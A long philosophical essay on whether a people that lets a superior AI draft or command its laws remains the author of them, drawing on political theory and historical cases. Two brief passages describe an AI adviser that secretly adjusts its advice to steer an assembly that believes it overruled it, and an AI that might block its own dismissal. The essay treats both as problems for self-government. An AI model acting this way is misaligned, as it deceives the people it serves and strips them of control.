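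The case for deferring gets stronger when the adviser is a wise AI. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), presents our reluctance to recognise moral experts as a problem for people who believe in moral facts, since we readily trust experts about other difficult facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, who is no better placed to know the answer than we are. If that is the whole explanation, the suspicion should disappear when the AI knows better. Hills's objection would remain, because believing a more reliable adviser does not give a person any more understanding.

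### Can a whole people lack understanding?

Requiring every citizen to understand every law would be too demanding. Few drivers could explain why a speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour rather than 55, whoever set it. If obeying a law without understanding it made the law an imposition, nearly all laws in democracies would be impositions.

But a people, unlike a single person, can divide its understanding among its members. In a self-governing valley, a hydrologist might know what the wetlands do for the groundwater, a mother in one of the poorest streets might know what August is like without water, and a judge might be able to apply the law to a pond that nobody had thought of. Between them, they would have most of the abilities on Hills's list. Under the AI's command, they could all lose these abilities and the laws would be as good as before. So the worry about deference also applies to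 a people, but it becomes about whether enough citizens understand the laws to make, explain and revise them together.

Fileva thinks the debate has focused too much on individual believers. People often rely on moral intuitions they cannot explain, and hardly anyone objects, so lack of understanding cannot be why deference seems wrong. She traces our unease to a commitment to "collective moral governance", in which every competent adult has a duty, not just a right, to help the community work out what is right. Nobody has a similar duty to help with physics. This is why "Beth told me so" is a poor answer to someone who asks why you think a war is just.

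Her account mainly describes Western practice, and a common practice may not be worth keeping. One of her reasons for keeping it is that a community is more likely to find the truth if it consults everyone, since even the wisest person may not be wise enough. That reason fails against an AI that by stipulation decides better than any group. Her other reason is dignity, which Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day* helps to illustrate. The butler Stevens reflects that his disgraced employer at least made his own mistakes, while Stevens merely trusted him and cannot claim even that. If the valley's people trusted the AI, they would have no bad laws to regret, but like Stevens they could not say that they had made the important decisions themselves.

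A person can also obey a law without believing it is correct. Fileva points to two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V* who follow the king into battle but decline to judge whether his cause is just. Likewise, a farmer might keep to 50 units while believing she deserved 65. No proof has persuaded her, and she defers only to the AI's power to make law, not to its judgement, so for her the law is an imposition even if it is correct.

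### Lafont and blind deference

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a less demanding case against outside rule in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2019). She does not require people literally to author their laws, but she thinks they are simply coerced unless they can obey the laws because they see that the laws are at least reasonable. Since people will never agree on everything, she relies on institutions that let any citizen challenge a law and demand either proper reasons for it or a change. Her target is blind deference, by which she means deferring to people without any control over them.

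Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that everyone has to defer to others, and that much of this deference is not blind. A passenger on a sinking ship obeys the captain because she judges that the escape needs coordinating and that he is the best person to coordinate it. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, a sample of citizens met to discuss the options. Many arrived opposed to a president chosen by parliament and changed their minds, because they came to think that a direct election would be more likely to produce a party politician. Goodin thinks that people who had shared the participants' original opinion could reasonably update it when they heard about this. (Australians rejected the republic anyway.)

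Deference is blind, for Goodin, when a person has not used her own judgement in deciding whom to trust. He agrees that democracy requires control over rulers, but treats this as a separate requirement. The two definitions give different verdicts on the valley's farmers:

| | She and her neighbours can overrule the AI | Nobody can overrule the AI |
|---|---|---|
| She has examined its record and trusts it | Not blind for either philosopher | Blind for Lafont |
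| She follows it without thinking | Blind for Goodin | Blind for both |

Goodin's definition describes the farmer's state of mind better. She spent years checking the AI's forecasts, so it would be strange to call her blind merely because she could not vote it down. But Lafont's definition identifies what makes a law an imposition, since someone who carefully decides to trust a ruler can still find herself unable to withdraw that trust. Goodin does not claim otherwise, and he adds that nothing in his argument justifies demanding deference from people who are not persuaded by the reasons for it. He therefore defends citizens who choose to follow an AI's advice, but his argument does not justify commanding anyone else to follow it.

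It would also be hard to keep deference from becoming blind. Goodin wants people to have reason to think that those they trust share their values and deeper beliefs. Accurate forecasts would not give the farmer such a reason. She can judge the AI's values only by her own sense of what is fair, and that sense may weaken if she never uses it to decide anything.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that Lafont's objection applies to superintelligent AI because nobody would feel qualified to resist it. Goodin could answer that a person may have excellent grounds for deferring to such an AI. Revel and Pénigaud's stronger point is that consent has to be informed. When citizens vote, everyone can see that each person counts for one, and that everyone else can see it too. People have no comparable way to verify that a language model has given their views equal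 weight, so they do not know what they are consenting to.

### A source beyond question

The Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis held that whether a society is heteronomous depends on how it regards its laws. He argued in *The Imaginary Institution of Society* (1975) and later essays that every society creates its own institutions, but most hide this from themselves by attributing their laws to gods, ancestors, nature or the course of history, which places those laws beyond question. An autonomous society knows that it made its laws and keeps asking whether they are the right ones. Castoriadis admired ancient Athens, whose decrees began with a formula meaning "it seemed good to the council and the people".

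This is narrower than the usual sense of heteronomy, in which any law from outside counts. An assembly can be heteronomous in Castoriadis's sense if it gives the farms 65 units because the farmers' grandfathers had 65 and nobody thinks to ask why. If the valley's residents adopt the AI's draft after arguing about it, knowing that they could have chosen something else, they are not heteronomous. So whether the AI becomes an alien source of law depends partly on the people who live with it.

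Fileva gives examples of societies that encourage moral deference. Some believers look to a holy book, and the medieval philosopher William of Ockham held that even theft would be right if God commanded it. Some traditional moralities rely on elders or sages and do not expect anyone to discover new moral truths. The wise AI differs from these sources in that everyone knows people built it and, unlike an ancestor, it can answer questions. If it gives reasons for every law and lets anyone dispute them, its laws are open to question in a way that commandments are not.

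For Castoriadis, though, questioning a law has to be part of the people's power to change it. An Athenian who disliked a decree could propose another, and could prosecute the decree's proposer for breaking existing law, even after the assembly had passed it. Under command, a farmer may object as often as she likes, but the law changes only if the AI agrees with her. If it already knows everything relevant, it will seldom have reason to change its mind. After enough failed objections, people would probably stop making them and come to treat the AI as beyond question because of its record. Their confidence would be better founded than a believer's in an oracle, but they would be just as unused to thinking of the laws as something they could change.

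Castoriadis would also reject the stipulation. He thought politics was a matter of opinion rather than science, and that no standard outside a society could guarantee that its laws were right. A defender of the AI can reply that arithmetic is also beyond question and makes nobody less free.

### What explanations can do

If the trouble is that people receive results without proofs, the AI could supply the proofs. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from someone. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so she sees it herself. Her knowledge depends on his reliability if she takes his word for it, but on her own eyes if she looks. They call an AI that issues moral verdicts without reasons an authority machine, and they warn that its users could lose their moral skills through lack of practice. They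 prefer "inspiration machines", which question people and leave them to draw the conclusion.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* allows for something similar in ordinary conversation. It argues that a listener need not purely defer to the speaker, because her own beliefs and reasoning can play a significant part in what she learns. A good explanation from the AI might therefore let a farmer really understand the water law rather than just take it on trust.

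What people can come to see for themselves is limited by their patience, knowledge and ability, as Landes and colleagues point out. An explanation short enough for a busy farmer may leave out the considerations that settled the matter, or even be false. Revel and Pénigaud observe that current language models can produce plausible reasons for almost anything, which makes them poor at answering for their own choices. People invent excuses too, but a judge can be held to the principles she professes, and we expect her to care about them.

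A system can also be right for reasons that no citizen would accept. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, the philosopher John Tasioulas describes a system that could tell huskies from wolves by checking for snow in the picture. A legislating machine might likewise produce just laws by following a pattern unrelated to justice. People who obeyed it would be acting as reason required, but only by coincidence. Even if we stipulate that the wise AI has good reasons and states them honestly, its subjects would still have to trust its honesty wherever they could not follow the reasoning.

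Even a perfect explanation is not enough for the rationalist argument, because it can remove the feeling of imposition, and often the reason for complaint, without giving anyone the power to refuse. Suppose the AI explains its division so well that 90 of the valley's 100 voters understand and accept it, like the pupil who followed the proof. Under command, the law still binds the 10 who reject it, and it would have stood even if all 100 had rejected it. The 10 would also have to obey a law passed by an assembly's majority, but they could try to persuade their neighbours to repeal it.

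### Do political questions have correct answers?

The comparison with proof also assumes that laws can be correct in the way that theorems are, which someone might deny by treating politics as a matter of preference. Tasioulas rejects that view, although he is a critic of rule by AI, and argues that democracy should rest on citizens' considered judgements about the common good, not on a sum of their wants. This helps the rationalist, because a judgement can be mistaken in a way that a preference cannot.

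Revel and Pénigaud hold that no correct outcome exists independently of democratic procedures. Part of their evidence is that reasonable voting methods can produce different results from the same opinions, as they did when the farmer, the shopkeeper and the miller voted on the wetlands. So there may be no fact about what the voters want as a group.

This is good evidence against a machine meant to read the people's will, but it has less force against the wise AI, which looks for laws that are just and wise. Even if all the valley's voters wanted to leave the next village without water, they would be wrong. Anyone who agrees with that accepts that at least some political questions have wrong answers.

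But ruling out wrong answers may leave several acceptable ones. How much water the wetlands need to refill the groundwater within five years is a question about means, and the AI could find the answer. How much the valley should sacrifice now for farmers who are not yet born is a question about ends, as is whether to keep small family farms going when larger ones would grow more food. Berlin thought that genuine goods can conflict, with no single scale for measuring them. If he was right, well-informed people who reason perfectly could still rank these ends differently, and reasoning would not lead them all to the same law.

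The rationalist argument would then justify much less than it is meant to. It would cover laws against plain wrongs, such as draining the towns' drinking water to irrigate a golf course, because every citizen's reason would choose those laws, but it would not cover a choice among several just divisions of the water. If giving the farms anywhere from 48 to 52 units would be fair and prudent, nobody who enacted 50 could claim that the farmers' own reason had selected it. The AI would be choosing for the farmers, as an assembly would, and the choice would be an imposition unless they had some part in it.

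Tasioulas says that the intelligence of AI, even of a possible superintelligence, is narrowly instrumental and cannot grasp worthwhile values or the legitimate means of pursuing them. The wise AI escapes this objection only because we stipulate that it decides better than any human. But understanding several worthwhile values does not settle which of them a particular people should put first.

The valley can't easily choose the ends and leave the means to the AI, because the two are hard to separate. Suppose the citizens ask it to restore the groundwater at the lowest cost, and it finds that the cheapest way is to close the twelve smallest farms. Many citizens may realize only then that they care more about those farms than about the money. A wise AI would foresee this and look for another plan, but it would then be deciding how much the farms mattered to the valley before the citizens had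 decided for themselves.

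## Whether a people can delegate lawmaking and remain its author

The valley's citizens might reply that they want the AI to decide how much the small farms matter, and that by asking it to decide they make its decision their own. We already think this way about people who act for us. If a woman authorises her lawyer to buy a house and he signs the papers, she has bought it. Thomas Hobbes built a theory of the state on this idea.

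### Hobbes: authors of everything the sovereign does

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes calls someone who acts in another's name an actor, and the person who owns the action its author. He argues that a crowd becomes a single body when all its members authorise the same man or assembly to act for them. In chapter 17, each member tells the others, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself". Every subject is then the author of whatever the sovereign does, and cannot accuse the sovereign of injustice without accusing himself. On this view, farmers who get 50 units of water instead of 65 cannot complain that somebody else imposed the law on them, because they made the law themselves, through the AI.

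Rousseau thought a people dissolves itself when it promises simply to obey. Hobbes thought no people exists until individuals make such a promise, because only their representative unites them.

In Hobbes's sense, the author of an action is the person who must answer for it, who may not be the person who shaped it. A father who guarantees his son's debts may have to pay for a car he did not choose. Hobbes says that an agent ordinarily binds people only as far as his commission goes. But the sovereign's commission has no limits, so we cannot infer from his subjects' authorisation which laws they wanted.

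Hobbes also counts promises people make out of fear as binding. A defeated people that submits to a conqueror to save its life becomes the author of his laws, just as if it had chosen him freely. So if a wise AI seized the valley and made everyone choose between obedience and death, those who obeyed would have authored every law it made. Anyone who thinks conquest takes away a people's self-government needs a more demanding idea of authorship.

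### Giving up the power to take it back

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considers an individual who wants to make a similar bargain. He argues that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave, because the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free". We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their freedom. But this man's choice gives up all his later freedom, so respect for freedom is no reason to hold him to the contract.

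Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery applies to a wise master as well as a cruel one, though the AI's subjects would give up much less than a slave does. Mill accepts that living with others constantly requires people to limit their freedom, and objects only to their giving it up altogether. A people that permanently hands over all its lawmaking has given up its freedom to act as a body, even if its members remain free in private. If it can take the power back, it has not given up that freedom, so Mill's argument counts only against an irrevocable handover.

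A slavery contract binds only the person who signs it, while an irrevocable handover would also bind people not yet born. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that constitutions and laws should expire after that long. Madison replied that the living may fairly owe something for the improvements the dead leave them, and that people tacitly accept old laws when they choose not to repeal them.

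Madison's first point supports the AI's defenders, since later generations would inherit full wells and fair laws. His second supports them only if people can revoke the AI's rule, because leaving an arrangement in place counts as accepting it only when people could have repealed it.

### Ulysses and the ropes

Defenders of irrevocable rule can also argue that binding oneself is a way of using one's freedom. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), treats this as a rational response to a foreseeable weakness. People often defend constitutions in the same way, as a people's protection against its own later panics. The valley's farming districts might have such a weakness if they agree every spring that the towns need 30 units, then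 panic in the first dry week of summer and vote to keep the water. Putting the AI in command each spring would hold them to what they thought was right.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron objects that citizens who want to change their constitution may have reconsidered it rather than lost their reason. He imagines a woman who settles on one religious faith, locks up her theological library and tells a friend never to give her back the key. Some months later she has doubts and asks for it. If the friend refuses, he is taking sides in an argument she is having with herself, rather than protecting her from a temporary loss of reason.

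The AI's defenders can answer that any later doubts about a wise AI's laws would be mistaken. But they would then have to treat every future disagreement with the AI as a temptation the people should resist, so the people's judgement would count only in the vote to stop relying on that judgement.

Waldron also points out that handing decisions to judges is unlike tying oneself up, because a rope holds a person to what he has already decided, while judges decide new questions. Ulysses had chosen his course before the crew tied him to the mast. The AI would decide new questions, as judges do, so a valley that submitted to it permanently would not have chosen any of the laws that followed.

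Elster came to doubt the comparison too, concluding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. If the towns outvoted the farming districts by 55 to 45 to put the AI in command, the farming districts would not have bound themselves. Precommitment is therefore a good argument for a narrower arrangement. The farming districts could agree on a rule for dry years, let the AI apply it during the drought, and take back their power when it rained.

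### From advice to rule

Between advice and irrevocable rule there are several other roles that a people could give an AI.

| Arrangement | What keeps the people authors | What hollows out their authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | They propose, amend and decide | They cannot judge the alternatives, or the AI manages their responses |
| Drafting with ratification | They understand the draft and can afford to reject it | Rejection leaves them with something intolerable, or nobody can explain the draft |
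| Delegation by subject | They set the aim and make the other laws themselves | The AI changes the aim, or they hand over one subject after another |
| Delegation revocable by vote | They vote often and have someone else who could govern | They vote rarely, or nobody else knows how to govern |
| Irrevocable rule | Only the founding vote | The founders die |

An AI adviser leaves every decision to the people, but it can anticipate how they will respond. Noema cites Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four supercomputers steer the world economy. When managers tend to disobey them, the machines adjust their instructions so that the disobedience produces the right result. If the valley's assembly always gave the farms 5 units more than the AI advised, an AI that wanted them to have 50 could recommend 45. The assembly would believe it had overruled the AI, but it would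 have passed the law the AI wanted. Even an incorruptible AI might do this for the valley's good, so citizens who take its advice also need it to tell them what it really thinks is best.

Even honest advice from an AI may leave officials little to decide. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the possibility that an American president could do no better than follow an AI's recommendations, yet could not really understand them. Such a president would keep all the legal powers of the office but would have only the AI's record as a reason to use them one way rather than another. Voters would be in a worse position, since they could hardly judge a policy the president could not explain.

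Politicians already use AI to draft laws. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* mentions a congressman who finds Anthropic's model Claude invaluable for outlining legislation. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates, whose citizens do not vote on legislation, announced a plan to have AI help write and amend its laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues could fairly complain that he had kept this from them, but they had not lost their authorship of the law, because they knew what it would do and could have rejected it. Legislators regularly pass bills that civil servants wrote.

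Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that a people can let an AI draft its laws and remain autonomous if the people authorises them. He compares the AI to an assistant who orders furniture without asking. Her employer may feel wronged, even if he would have ordered the same furniture. If he has told her to make all such decisions, she does not wrong him, but he may still feel something is missing. Slater thinks a people must authorise its laws regularly, because autonomy is a feature of a whole life and not of one decision. The people must also be informed enough to be responsible for the results. It could not authorise the laws of an AI whose reasoning nobody could explain, though he thinks it is enough for some citizens to understand the explanation and pass it on.

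Slater wants the public to know something about both the policies and the reasons for them. Requiring knowledge of the policies is easier to defend. A farmer who doesn't know that the draft cuts her district's share of water has not agreed to the cut in any useful sense. If she knows about the cut but cannot follow the hydrology behind it, she is like most people who support a government's budget. But she may need the reasons to decide whether to reject the draft, so a people that never learned them would gradually lose the ability to use its vote effectively.

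Delegation by subject lets a people set the aim and leave the means to someone else. Since 1997 British governments have set a target for inflation and left the Bank of England to choose the interest rate. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe an ideal form of delegation to software, in which the software only carries out its users' aims and the users know that relying on it could change their beliefs and perhaps their values. They then imagine a company whose software follows sounder principles than the government asked for. The community is better off, but they call this a benign technocracy rather than self-government. The same objection would apply to a wise AI that managed the valley's sluices and quietly improved on the residents' idea of fairness.

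In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot from the government's website, and promised public tenders free of corruption. Although this seemed to delegate a whole subject, El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that he was not delegating final decisions to Diella. A year later, officials had barely finished writing the project's technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). By then, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over claims that its managers had rigged tenders, although nothing suggested that anyone had used Diella to do so.

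In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to Diella by 39 opposition members of parliament, largely on procedural grounds. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court's full reasons describe Diella as a data-processing tool without legal personality, not a minister. The court added that AI cannot transfer or replace public powers, and that the official given a power by law always remains responsible for its use. This rule ensures that somebody has to answer for each decision, which is authorship in Hobbes's sense, but it cannot ensure that the official understood the decision or would have known how to make a different one.

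If a people delegates all its lawmaking but can revoke the delegation by a vote, whether it remains the author of its laws depends a lot on how often it votes. Slater mentions a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep its AI. Someone who was seventeen at one vote would be sixty-seven at the next, and by Jefferson's figures most of the people who had voted the first time would be dead. Frequent votes are not enough on their own. If no citizen had drafted a law for thirty years, the citizens might keep the AI only because they had no one to replace it. The AI must also be unable to block its own dismissal, even when it is sure that the citizens are making a mistake, because otherwise they would be voting by its permission.

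Lazar describes collective self-determination as enough people actually shaping the world in accordance with their values, which requires more than a right to dismiss the ruler. He argues that power to shape the shared terms of people's lives is presumptively opposed to collective self-determination unless that power in some sense expresses the collective's will. An all-powerful AI that nobody had authorised would clearly conflict with collective self-determination. An AI that citizens re-elected every four years is harder to judge. Its authority would come from the people it served, as Lazar thinks proper authority should, but citizens who only ever voted to keep it would do little to shape the world. Lazar allows that good results might override the objection, though they would not fully answer it.

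### Perfect politicians and personal bots

An elected AI might leave voters as much authorship as they have now, since they do not write their laws today either. Lechterman mentions Alisa, a chatbot that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. He doubts that a chatbot could do a politician's job, which includes striking deals with colleagues and managing staff. The wise AI could do all of that, and the valley's citizens could elect it for a four-year term and then decide whether to reelect it.

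Voters author laws through their representatives partly because they can choose representatives who share their aims, as Lovett and Zuehl's account requires. If every candidate were a wise AI, voters would have little to choose between. Wherever one law was clearly the most just and prudent, every candidate would propose it. Voters who wanted a different direction would have to elect someone less wise or limit their choice to questions on which several laws were equally good.

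The physicist César Hidalgo proposes instead, as Lechterman describes it, that each citizen train her own bot on her views. The bots would negotiate to design and approve laws, and might eventually replace politicians. This scheme would reflect far more of what people want than a vote for one candidate does, and no citizen would have to rely on a representative her neighbours had chosen.

Suppose the valley's 100 bots negotiate overnight and agree on 52 units of water for the farms, 29 for the towns and 19 for the wetlands. In the morning, a farmer learns that her bot gave up some water for a new road. She might well have made that trade herself, but neither she nor the people on the other side made it. Lechterman objects that the scheme neglects public debate, through which people develop their preferences and discover which ones they can defend. The farmer can retrain her bot or switch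 it off, but the law will still bind her, so controlling her bot does not give her a share in controlling the law.

Existing AI agents would make poor delegates. Free Systems reports that agents changed their stated political views after repetitive work, and that small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals could reverse an AI's voting recommendations. The companies that own the models could also alter the agents whenever they liked. In another experiment, a group of agents tried to govern themselves, and their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing. Better technology and public ownership might solve these problems, but citizens would still have no part in the bargaining.

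Lechterman reports the argument that people would feel alienated from a world whose laws did not come from their own agency, even if the laws served their interests. Loyal bots would reduce this alienation if they brought their bargains back for citizens to discuss, amend and vote on. The farmer could then tell her neighbours that she would rather have the water than the road.

### A people that always says yes

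Suppose the valley keeps its right to reject the AI's drafts, but the drafts are always excellent. Every year the citizens have good reason to vote yes, and they do. After sixty years, nobody can remember a draft that failed. The citizens still have the right to overrule the AI and could use it, so Lafont's charge of blind deference does not obviously apply, but it is hard to say whether the valley still makes its own laws.

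Approving every draft need not be a bad sign. A woman who has never wanted to leave her husband is not trapped in her marriage, provided that she could and would leave if he became violent. In the same way, the valley's votes mean something as long as the citizens would reject a bad draft. But after sixty good drafts, they have had no practice in recognising a bad one and have no evidence that they still could.

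A power can also disappear in practice while it remains in law. The last British monarch to refuse to approve a bill was Queen Anne, in 1708. In 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. Nobody had abolished the power to refuse, but everyone had come to rely on the monarch's signature, and a refusal would have caused a crisis. No one now considers the monarch an author of Britain's laws. If the valley's farmers planted their crops and its engineers set the sluices before each vote, assuming the measure would pass, the citizens would be in much the same position.

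Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, fear that whole societies will drift in this direction. They argue that an AI that governed better than people would tempt us to let it set our priorities as well as carry them out. Giving it blanket authority would end democracy in any real sense, even if nobody intended this. They also think that control in principle is not enough, because decades of experience with automation show that people fail to use such controls. Democratic institutions must be both able and expected to exercise control.

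The valley's citizens could at least find out whether they were still able to refuse a law. Airport security managers use software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a harmless bag, to check that the staff are paying attention. The AI could similarly submit a draft law that left the poorest streets without water, and withdraw it if it passed. If several such drafts passed, the citizens would know that their vote had become a formality. But they could only test themselves on faults they were able to notice, and they might resent an AI that set traps for them.

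A better remedy would be to give citizens real choices. Where several divisions of the water would be just, the AI could publish a few that favoured different aims. Citizens would then have to argue about what they wanted, and nobody would go thirsty whichever side won. The AI would still decide what was on the list, but citizens could reduce that power by submitting their own divisions for it to check. This would give them more authorship than a yes-or-no vote on a single draft, and the result would still be just.

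It would not help where only one law was just. The citizens would have every reason to pass that law, and could stay practiced at refusing only by sometimes rejecting a draft they ought to accept. Some of them would then live under a worse law so that the valley could keep its power to refuse.

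## Whether better outcomes can make up for lost self-rule

Whether anyone should live under a worse law so that the valley can go on ruling itself depends on how much self-rule is worth compared with good laws. There are four main answers:

- Self-rule has no worth of its own, as instrumentalists hold.
- It has some worth, but a large enough improvement in the laws can outweigh it.
- It has worth only when the people's decisions are at least decent.
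- It has priority over any improvement in the laws, however large.

### The valley in numbers

Suppose we could score the valley's laws from 0 to 100 by how well they meet people's needs and respect their rights, regardless of who made them. The AI's laws score 100. The assembly's laws score 70, but they would score 85 if the valley divided the seats fairly and the assembly took more of the AI's advice. Suppose we could also measure the value of self-rule in the same points.

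| Worth of self-rule | Assembly's laws score 70 | Assembly's laws score 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AI, by 100 to 70 | AI, by 100 to 85 |
| 20 points | AI, by 100 to 90 | Assembly, by 105 to 100 |
| 40 points | Assembly, by 110 to 100 | Assembly, by 125 to 100 |
| 40 points, but only if the laws score at least 75 | AI, by 100 to 70 | Assembly, by 125 to 100 |
| More than any improvement in the laws | Assembly | Assembly |

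The valley's assembly should keep its power if self-rule is worth more than the gap between its laws and the AI's. The AI's good advice helps narrow that gap, which is 30 points before the reforms and 15 after them. The reforms therefore change the verdict for anyone who thinks self-rule is worth between 15 and 30 points.

Lovett and Zuehl allow that self-government may have value only if it is of "sufficient quality", which leaves room for a floor. But a rigid floor of 75 would have the odd result that an assembly that improved its laws from 74 to 75 would raise its total from 74 to 115. More plausibly, self-rule gains value gradually as people use it better. If it were worth one point for each point the laws scored above 60, the assembly's total would be 80 before the reforms and 110 after them, and it would match the AI's total when its laws scored 80.

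A single score also doesn't show who suffers. Laws that score 70 might suit the farmers very well but leave the poorest streets without water. The households there could more easily accept a minimum that protected each person, such as a rule that nobody may go without drinking water. The valley could enforce that rule without putting the AI in command. The AI could block any division of water that broke the rule, and the assembly would decide everything else.

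Hardly anyone gives self-rule absolute priority. John Rawls comes closest in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he ranks basic liberties, including the right to vote, ahead of economic gains. But he applies this ranking only once a society is well enough off for people to exercise their liberties, and he allows some liberties to be limited to protect other liberties. He also allows that Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated might be just if it made everyone else's liberties more secure. So a follower of Rawls could refuse to give up lawmaking in exchange for more water, but might still have to consider giving it up if the AI protected freedom of religion much better than the assembly did.

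### Outweighed or replaced

Suppose a family pays for a child's operation by selling the house where three generations grew up. They are right to sell it, and the operation is worth more to them than the house, but it does not replace the house.

Kant thought that a thing with dignity has no equivalent, but it doesn't follow that nobody may ever give such a thing up. The house has no equivalent either, and the family should still sell it. Someone can therefore believe both that good laws cannot replace self-rule and that the valley should put the AI in command. Lovett and Zuehl take roughly this position on the legislative algorithm, since they find weighty reasons to adopt it and still expect a loss. Lechterman thinks it is unclear how much people's interest in not being alienated from their laws should count, and suspects that many would trade it for a dramatic reduction in injustice. Those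 who did would lose something they valued, even if the trade was worth making.

If the AI's laws outweigh the loss of self-rule without fully making up for it, the valley should still hand over as few decisions as it can, keep its citizens in practice at governing themselves, and take back its power if the assembly could make laws that scored 85. It would have no reason to do any of this if the AI's laws fully made up for the loss.

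A ruler that overrides people's self-rule for a better outcome may also owe them something. In 1957 Parliament let the city of Liverpool flood the Welsh village of Capel Celyn for a reservoir, although 35 of the 36 Welsh members voted against the bill and the other did not vote. The village was under water by 1965, and the city council apologised in 2005. Someone who thinks Liverpool's need for water justified the reservoir can also think the apology was right, because the city had overruled people who had a claim to decide. An instrumentalist, who values self-rule only for its results, can explain the apology as a way to repair relations between neighbours, but she cannot say that it acknowledged a loss of self-rule that mattered in itself.

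### Rule by a foreign power

Colonial rulers often claimed that they governed people better than those people could govern themselves. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under "advanced nations", on the grounds that their peoples could not yet stand by themselves. Colonial powers often used such claims to excuse theft and forced labour, so the historical case against them rests mostly on those abuses. Philosophers have asked whether foreign rule would still have wronged people if the claims had been true.

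Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonial rule would be wrong even if it governed well, because it creates and maintains a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. A colonial governor could build hospitals and run honest courts without changing those terms. Stilz reaches the same conclusion from people's "maker" interests, meaning their interests in helping to shape the institutions that govern them.

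Laura Valentini is more sceptical. In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), she points out that a home-grown despot also denies his subjects equal terms. If claims belong only to individuals, it is hard to say what further wrong a foreign despot does them. Anyone who thinks there is a further wrong has to hold that a people has claims as a group, which many philosophers are reluctant to accept.

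The wise AI has no country, so the question of whether foreign despots are worse than local ones does not apply to it. Ypi's argument condemns the AI's rule only if the AI counts as a party to the association, because then it and the citizens are on very unequal terms. If the AI is more like a procedure, the citizens are the only parties, and they are on equal terms with one another. Stilz's argument applies in both cases, because the citizens would not be making their own institutions in either.

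Guinea is a rare case of a people that voted on whether to leave an empire after hearing what they would lose by leaving. In August 1958, Charles de Gaulle told a crowd in Conakry that Guinea could have independence by voting against his new French constitution, and that France would respond accordingly. The Guinean leader Sékou Touré had just said that his people preferred poverty in freedom to riches in slavery. In September, more than 95 percent of voters rejected the constitution. France withdrew its officials, ended its aid and removed equipment.

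Many Guineans remembered forced labour, which France had abolished only in 1946, so they were not turning down a good ruler. They also did not know what would follow independence. Touré became a dictator, and thousands of people died in his prisons before his death in 1984. France's other African territories accepted the constitution, and most were independent by the end of 1960 anyway. The vote still shows that a people may accept hardship to stop being ruled by others, but its aftermath shows that independence can leave them with no more say over their laws than they had before.

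Newfoundland, a self-governing dominion, gave up self-rule for the sake of better government. By 1933 interest on its debts was taking up most of its revenue, and its legislature agreed to suspend itself. From 1934 a governor and six appointed commissioners, three of them British, ruled without elections. Living standards rose during the Second World War, mainly because the Americans and Canadians built military bases there. In a referendum in June 1948, only 14 percent of voters chose to keep the commission, while 45 percent wanted their own elected government back and 41 percent wanted to join Canada. In a second vote the following month, 52 percent chose Canada.

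Most Newfoundlanders therefore wanted to elect their rulers again, although they were better off than when they had last done so. But campaigners for joining Canada had emphasized its family allowances, and a narrow majority accepted a small share in governing a large country instead of full control of their own. The view that self-rule is valuable but can be outweighed by other goods fits this result much better than the view that self-rule has priority over them.

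Subjects of a foreign power, like those of the wise AI, cannot amend its laws or dismiss it. But unlike the AI, a foreign power has a people of its own, whose interests it usually puts first, and it treats one people as inferior to another. Much of what colonised people resented was this contempt, which the AI would not show its subjects. Colonised people could also reasonably expect to govern themselves better than the colonial power had, whereas the valley's people would know that their own laws would be worse than the AI's.

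In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared, by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions, that a lack of political or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The word "pretext" suggests that rulers who cited their subjects' unreadiness were insincere. The wise AI would be sincere, so a defender of self-rule has to explain why its sincerity does not matter. She might point out that adults can be entitled to run their own affairs even when someone else would run them better.

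### What people will pay to keep a decision

In everyday life it is hard to tell whether people want to decide for themselves or only distrust whoever would decide for them. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these motives by paying people to play a game and then putting a monetary value on their choices.

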